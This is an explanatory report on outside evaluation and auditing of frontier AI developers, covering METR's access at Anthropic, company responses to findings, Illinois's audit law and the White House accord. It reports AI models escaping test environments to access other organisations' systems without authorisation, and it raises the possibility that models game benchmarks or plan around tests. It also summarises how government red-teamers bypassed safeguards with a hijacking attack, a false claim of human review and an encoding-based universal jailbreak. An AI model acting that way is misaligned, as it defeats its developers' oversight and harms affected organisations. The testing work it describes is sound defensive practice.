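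Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic also says evaluators should have expertise and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

A Ukrainian news story by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives more detail on Anthropic's terms. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built.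 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content.

On paper, these terms fix several weaknesses of the spring pilot. METR can question staff and look for information itself instead of waiting for the company to send it, and it can openly criticise a redaction.

### Whether this amounts to oversight

Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an October article for the legal website Just Security, whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Other critics had already raised more specific doubts about METR's independence and powers, who pays the evaluators, and what they can measure.

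SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

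The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic could end METR's access if it disliked METR's conclusions, though doing so would bring bad publicity, especially after Anthropic announced the arrangement so prominently. Anthropic and Amodei both compare the arrangement to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their conclusions.

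Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will also pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. This payment makes Accenture a second-party evaluator, while METR is a third-party one, although Anthropic describes both as independent.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. When the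 access was announced, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

### The November reports

Three weeks later, METR published two reports with some evidence on these doubts. For the first, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

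Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, and arguably responsible if faster progress is itself dangerous. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. Perhaps older terms still applied because the work began in August.

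The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the automated research section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had read a private version of the risk report that differed from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public wording wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than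 too low, but the wording sounded much more certain than the company was. Nobody outside the company could have noticed this without seeing both versions.

This is decent evidence against the idea that METR's social ties make it useless as a critic. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, and it disclosed how much Anthropic had removed. An earlier review also had some effect. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and the second accounted for changes it expected the company to make to the public text.

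However, the redactions support Cotra's worry. If outsiders can't see the evidence behind a conclusion, they can't argue about whether METR weighed it correctly, and other evaluators can't turn the method into a standard. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. So far, the public has METR's judgement and a table of which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. No second evaluator has seen the same evidence and published a view of it.

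## What companies did with outside findings

METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it couldn't make the company act on it. The same is true of almost all outside testers of frontier models. In November 2026, the Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure how often the companies act anyway. Casper had already argued for giving auditors deeper access, so the study didn't come from a neutral party.

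### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, then narrowed them down in two steps.

They first kept the 211 adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard. They decided what counts as a hazard using frontier developers' safety frameworks, which list the dangers those developers say they will guard against. A company can't easily dismiss a problem as trivial if its industry's frameworks list it as a danger. However, this method excludes any harm missing from the frameworks.

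The 909 findings that dropped out may still have been useful. A test that finds a model safe is worth having, but it gives the company nothing to fix. Results that don't name the model can't be followed up either. UK AISI, for example, withheld the names of four leading models it assessed, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025).

Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers counted a public response to a finding as "specific and proportionate" only if the company published a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86%) received no such response.

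Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action. That isn't surprising, since few governments could order an AI company to repair a model during most of this period. Companies therefore nearly always decided for themselves whether to respond.

### Flaws that companies repaired

Companies sometimes credit outside testers publicly. In July 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer to carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that the testers found. At first the flaws looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The testers then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half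 the time and could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This seems to meet the study's definition, but a strict coder might not call the mitigation specific because OpenAI didn't say what it had changed. The repair also came after release.

UK AISI started earlier in the process. In May 2025 it began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to further train its classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden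 content. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Anyone developing a way through them would probably have triggered enough warnings to get banned.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives similar examples. Government testers got past Anthropic's early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request. It encoded harmful conversations in a form the classifiers didn't catch. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of only blocking this one technique.

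These cases are good evidence that outside testing can improve a product, sometimes before release. It is harder to say how many of the repairs were made that early, because neither company gives dates for most of them. Anthropic says only that testers found flaws both before and after deployment.

Both companies had an interest in describing the work favourably. The governments backed their accounts in general terms. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same.

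OpenAI also gave the testers at UK AISI unusual help. It provided models with some guardrails removed, let the testers read the safety monitors' reasoning, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. An academic who publishes a paper about a released model usually has no such relationship with the company, so companies may respond to academics less often.

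### How far to trust the 86%

A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without saying who found the problem. The study counts both as no response. For most of the 179 findings to have led to a repair, companies would have to have fixed at least 65 of the 154 problems with no documented response. That number is high but conceivable. In December 2025 UK AISI reported that AI safeguards had improved, though it could still get past those of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). Companies must therefore have been strengthening their safeguards, and outside findings may have prompted part of that work.

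The sample could also miss successes because it starts from published reports, and a tester may tell only the company about a flaw. When outsiders tested a Google DeepMind model, the company's own experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers. Results like these may never reach the public, whether or not the company acts on them.

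Outside evaluations are also a minority of the evaluations that developers cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal. The Belfer count does not cover what companies did with the outside evaluations.

Coding the responses also takes judgement. If a test shows that a model can plan a cyberattack, there is no single bug to patch, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a better filter is a proportionate response. OpenAI's account of its work with UK AISI would also be hard to code, because OpenAI wrote that "some" of the reports led to one kind of fix and some to another, without matching each report to a repair. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings published in the summer of 2026. But these problems would have to be severe to reverse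 the result. If the coders were wrong about 30 of the 154, the share without a documented response would still be 69%.

A more basic limit is that the study has no comparison group. It has no matching figure for flaws that companies' own staff found, or for flaws in ordinary software, so it can't show whether 86% is unusual. It also can't show that the 25 documented responses wouldn't have happened without the outside evaluators, since a company might have found the same flaw on its own a week later.

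The researchers conclude only that there is "limited public evidence" of companies consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. That conclusion is well supported, unlike the stronger claim that companies ignored 86% of serious findings.

### Why private repairs aren't enough

Even if companies privately repaired most of the 154 problems, outsiders couldn't tell those repairs from doing nothing. Researchers in New York had the same difficulty with employers that posted no audit. A hospital choosing between two chatbots couldn't tell which company deals with reported faults. Other developers whose models had the same weakness wouldn't hear about it.

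In 2026 UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't confirm that the update worked because a configuration problem prevented it from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

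The Belfer Center study's definition requires a documented mitigation but not proof that it worked. Some of the 25 documented responses may therefore have failed, so the study could overstate or understate the number of effective repairs.

To judge a safeguard, a tester also needs to know how the model behaves without it. Suppose a chatbot gives useful help with 2% of dangerous requests. Its safeguards may be blocking nearly everything, or the model may know so little that the safeguards hardly matter. In March 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that government and independent evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards already in place. By September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the government institutes less protected versions of their models.

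Companies are right not to publish working jailbreaks, but they could still disclose who reported a flaw, how serious it was, when it was fixed and whether the tester confirmed the repair. Software companies already publish much of this for ordinary security flaws, using a shared public catalogue called CVE. Under its *CVE assignment policy*, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of such flaws within three business days. The policy excludes jailbreaks and other unsafe model behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels.

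Repeating the original test would be better evidence of what a company changed than any announcement, as the re-test of *Gender Shades* showed. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to repeat, because a tester who keeps asking a chatbot about pathogens may lose the account before finishing.

### The duties that other industries impose

Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler also compared AI evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, modelled on those industries, could make AI companies act on findings more consistently.

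*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) draws a similar comparison with aviation, where checks on an aircraft continue after certification for as long as it is in service. Drug companies must keep monitoring side effects after a medicine is approved, because trials miss some long-term harms. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), people in European civil aviation must report safety incidents, and organisations and authorities share the information. Airlines can therefore learn from each other's near misses, whereas an AI developer may never hear that a competitor's model was jailbroken.

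Outside evaluators of AI still need developers' permission for access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that UK AISI would not be able to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a new model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means.

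A duty to respond would require the company to answer a serious finding by a deadline, though the answer could be that the evaluator was wrong. Large online platforms in the EU already have to reply formally to their auditors within a month. A duty to remediate would go further and require the company to repair, restrict or withdraw the model. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the companies' own frameworks mostly leave major actions to their discretion.

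Verification means that someone outside the company tests the repair. The same paper gave Anthropic's framework 50% on replication by third parties. Anthropic had promised to publish key materials and consult outside experts, but it didn't require that outsiders repeat its tests. Follow-up means also checking later versions of the product. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the access needed to reassess them.

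Verification might be the easiest of these to add, because an evaluator who has found a flaw already has a test for it. UK AISI could presumably have checked GPT-5.5's final safeguards fairly quickly if it had been able to run them.

The comparison with other industries has limits. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that AI changes quickly, and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about the outcome of a drug trial or the standard for a safe aircraft. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that AI operates across borders, that some of its harms may be irreversible, and that an AI system might understand a test and plan around it. These differences are good reasons not to copy aviation's rules wholesale, but they do little to justify having no duty to respond, since a company can reply to a report within 30 days even if nobody agrees on how to measure catastrophic risk.

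Whoever enforces such duties would need some independence from both politicians and companies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre was supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

Companies could accept all five duties by contract, and investors, insurers and cloud providers could make them a condition of doing business. But *Who Can Say No?* warns that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a company ordered to stop years of valuable work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. The paper therefore recommends using contracts to build expertise while legislators write laws that provide for licensing, compulsory reporting and penalties.

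## Illinois's audit law and the White House accord

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to have a yearly audit by an outside auditor from 2028. On 29 September, six of the largest developers promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors, but the accord sets no penalty for breaking that promise.

### Which developers Illinois covers

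The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The audit duty covers only "large" frontier developers, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

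This test is harder to evade than the one in New York City's hiring law because it doesn't depend on how a company describes its own decisions. But a well-funded start-up could train a model as powerful as any on the market and be exempt from an audit because it hasn't sold much yet.

The act is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

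- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight, or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Like California's law, the act therefore leaves out social harms such as chatbots that reinforce delusions.

From January 2028, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

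### Following a framework and having a good one

Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether a company has complied with the act's section on frameworks and the reports that go with them. This includes whether the company wrote a framework on the ten topics, followed it, and published the required information when it released a model. The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model, though the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the audits as safety audits of the models themselves.

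Suppose one company promises not to release a model that gives biology students measurably more help in making a pathogen than a search engine does. Another promises to withhold a model only if its executives conclude that it would enable a mass-casualty attack. Both have set a threshold, and the act doesn't specify where it should be. The auditor would check that the first company ran its tests and that the second company's executives met and reached a conclusion. The second company could release a far more dangerous model and still get a clean audit, even though the first could be in breach for skipping a test.

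Companies have a reason to promise less in their frameworks, since breaking a promise can lead to a fine. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor may notice that a threshold is too lax, but the act calls for recommendations only on how the company can ensure compliance.

Still, knowing whether companies do what they say is useful. On the day the White House announced its accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An auditor with access to the internal records could have established whether the executives broke OpenAI's own rules. The act also requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal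 controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. FTI answered a similar question in its audit of X.

The same section of the act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Auditors see the unredacted versions of what the company published, so they could spot differences like the one METR found between Anthropic's public and private wording. A court would have to decide whether such a difference is "materially" misleading.

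### The auditor's independence and access

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring subcontractors with that expertise. Nobody licenses auditors or approves the company's choice of auditor.

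The company can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make the fee depend on the result. The company chooses and pays the auditor, so these will be second-party audits, like those in New York and the EU. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract counts. The EU's platform rules are clearer about related services and, unlike Illinois's law, limit how long a company can keep the same auditor. Illinois allows individual members of the audit team to have conflicts of interest, but the report must disclose them.

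The company must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. This clearly covers documents, but the act doesn't mention interviewing staff or querying a model, so an auditor who wants to do either may have to argue that the phrase covers it. The company can also require the auditor to work on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These restrictions protect secrets, but they make it hard for an auditor who leaves with few notes to defend a disputed finding, and for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

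The auditor must describe in the report the method and the kind of information reviewed, list the people involved, and state whether the company "substantially complied", describing any material deviations. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

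Companies may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. But the act doesn't give the auditor the right to comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, a right METR negotiated for its work at Anthropic.

The company sends state officials only a redacted copy of the audit report, and it can keep the redactions even if they ask to see the report. The act also exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. Until they do, the people enforcing the law may know much less than the auditor.

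### Fines and enforcement

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for most penalties. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be fined for failing to get the audit done, breaking its own framework, making misleading statements or not reporting a serious incident. It can't be fined just for ignoring the auditor's recommendations, and unlike the EU's rules for large platforms, the act doesn't require it to reply to them.

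A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers, and negligible for the leading developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four levels would cost $1 million or more. On financial grounds alone, a company might do as well to skip its first audit and pay the fine, though bad publicity and the higher fine for a repeat offence make that unlikely. The fines are probably most useful for getting a case into court, where the Attorney General can demand evidence.

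The state's emergency management agency administers the law day to day. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), companies must send the agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Some of the agency's work starts a year before the audits. From January 2027, large developers must file a statement of who they are and who owns them before they can develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and they face a $1,000 fine for each day they are late. The agency must have a form ready by then, and must estimate its costs so that it can divide them among the developers. These charges should help pay for specialists, whom an emergency agency is unlikely to have already.

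### How the audit clause reached Illinois

Illinois revived the idea of requiring outside audits, which California and New York had dropped. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required them yearly from 2026. The Illinois act shares many of the bill's details, including the lead auditor's signature and the rule on keeping reports for five extra years. Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He didn't object to audits in particular.

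State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with SB 53. A version from that July would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature passed the bill in September without them. New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit clause before the legislature passed it in June 2025. California kept a much weaker duty. Companies must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, and they can comply by disclosing that none were. The Illinois law is the first in the United States to require audits, as Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois legislators also had a separate bill before them, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which provided for audits of large frontier developers and child protection duties for chatbot providers.

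Illinois's audit clause is weaker than the one in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, though the wording is similar. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. Auditors would have checked compliance with those duties as well as with the company's own plan, so they would almost certainly have had to consider whether the plan was good enough. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could have been fined. Illinois's law includes none of these provisions, and that compromise may well be why it passed.

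### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

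The accord is about a page long, plus a page of signatures. It calls for four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are supposed to ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
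3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The concern about break-ins came from recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents of their own.

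Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way, and the design has some merit. Executives who want to release a model quickly will find it harder to suppress a report that goes straight to the board than one that goes only to them. Directors can also order the company to fix a problem, which no outside auditor can do. However, the directors work for the company too, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace them. None of the four layers sends findings to the government or the public.

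| | Illinois act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an auditor | Every developer above the computing and revenue limits | The six companies that signed |
| What the auditor assesses | Compliance with the rules on frameworks and reports | Whether the company's controls are working |
| Auditor's qualifications | Demonstrated competence, with access to frontier safety experts | Not defined |
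| Independence | No financial interest; no fee tied to the result | Required but not defined |
| Who receives the findings | State officials and the public, with redactions | A committee of the board |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

On the second row, the accord is arguably more demanding than the Illinois law. A company may run every test its framework calls for and still have a filter that lets through requests for help with a biological weapon. An Illinois auditor could report that the company had complied, while an auditor under the accord ought to report that the filter didn't work. But auditors also need a standard for deciding whether a control works, and the accord leaves that to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

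Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord's text mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but sets no conditions for doing so.

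### The December deadlines

The accord itself contained no dates. The White House's AI task force filled that gap at a meeting with the companies on 3 December. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the group. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each of the six companies committed to

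- form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls, all by 31 December 2026,
- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and
- aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by the same date to review compliance.

The dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing. By January, journalists can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

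The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to write the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably use. This could be harmless, or even useful if the auditors persuade the companies to write stricter standards. But a company will also know who its auditor is, and perhaps how strict, when it decides what to promise. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, adds that the "key areas" the new controls must monitor were still not fully defined.

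The Federal Trade Commission could conceivably give the accord some force, because it can sue companies for deceiving consumers and has done so over broken privacy promises. A company that announced an independent audit and then didn't have one might face the same charge. But it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise when the promise is vague.

### Who could do the audits

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column first published in the *Chicago Tribune*, objects that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". This is mostly true. Accountants know how to examine controls and evidence, and organisations such as METR know how to examine models, but few firms have much experience of both. "Generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from accounting, and frontier AI has no generally accepted equivalent.

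The reply is that a profession seldom develops until someone is required to hire its members. Illinois allowed 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits, and Brundage and colleagues thought the lowest of their audit levels was already feasible in January 2026. However, New York City's hiring law also created a market for audits, and some of those audits were worthless.

The accord will test the supply of auditors much sooner, since six large companies agreed to hire them within 28 days. Some of the most qualified candidates already have ties to the companies. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for *Fortune*, that the accord has a serious loophole because it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives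 the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then audits them.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and wants auditors to have minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Those rules would favour firms like Schellman over a small non-profit. But anyone can see that the definitions are missing, so the criticism doesn't depend on trusting Desai. The example would also be a problem in Illinois, where the act doesn't clearly stop a company from being audited by the firm that designed its controls.

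Desai also points to work that could become part of a profession. The accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC have combined an established type of security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is closer to certifying a product than to auditing a frontier developer, but it combines the two kinds of expertise in one engagement.

### Checklists, cost and federal policy

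Another worry is that companies will treat the Illinois audit as a formality. The platform audits in Europe give some reason to expect this, since most auditors there checked procedures and paperwork. Supporters can answer that even a paperwork audit improves on the laws in California and New York, under which outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for what it did. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. The law firm advises companies on such rules, so it has some interest in presenting them as important, but its description is fair if "verification" means checking that a company followed its own framework.

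Cost is a weaker objection, because smaller developers are exempt and the larger ones can easily afford the fee. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, argues more generally in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

The objection most likely to defeat the law is that frontier AI should have one national set of rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws in California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, and DLA Piper (2026) sees such a standard emerging for transparency. Both descriptions are partly true. A company can use much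 the same framework and incident reports in all three states, but only Illinois requires the audit. The company needs to do only one audit, which will be just as informative to people in the other states.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that federal law override state AI laws. This was still a proposal in July 2026. If Congress passes it by the end of 2027, before the first Illinois audit falls due, the audit duty could disappear before any audit is required.

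The Illinois General Assembly prepared for a milder kind of federal action by letting developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois act. The federal rules must include incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The accord's four layers include no duty to report incidents, so signing it wouldn't excuse a company from the Illinois audit.

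The accord could still shape that audit. Illinois requires auditors to follow best practices and companies to describe how they incorporate the industry's consensus on those practices. If no public body writes best practices before 2028, the most obvious source will be whatever the accord's signatories have agreed among themselves.

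## Licensed private verifiers and the question of who pays

Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor, but nobody will license the auditors or tell them how safe a model has to be. Several other states and some members of Congress instead want a government to approve private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers against set standards. Much of the thinking behind this approach comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar arrangement, which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay also on the Institute for Law and AI's website.

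### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark released their proposal in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI, and updated it in 2026. They call it regulatory markets. As Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe it, the system would work like this:

1. A government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's software approves fraudulent payments, or a principle, such as a "reasonably low" accident rate for self-driving cars.
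2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete for their business.
4. The private regulator works out the detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome it set.

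A private regulator would do more than an Illinois auditor, who checks whether a company kept to its own framework. It would write the rules and might build its own tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests the bank's AI on them. Hadfield and Clark think somebody needs to invent such tools and that the public sector is unlikely to.

Their case rests on two shortages, the first of which they call a technical deficit. Under Canada's safety rules, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. AI laws contain no test this precise for whether a system is "fair" or "robust". Statisticians have many measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy them all at once. Governments hope that standards bodies will fill in the details, but a leading international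 standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, mostly requires companies to set their own objectives and document how they pursue them.

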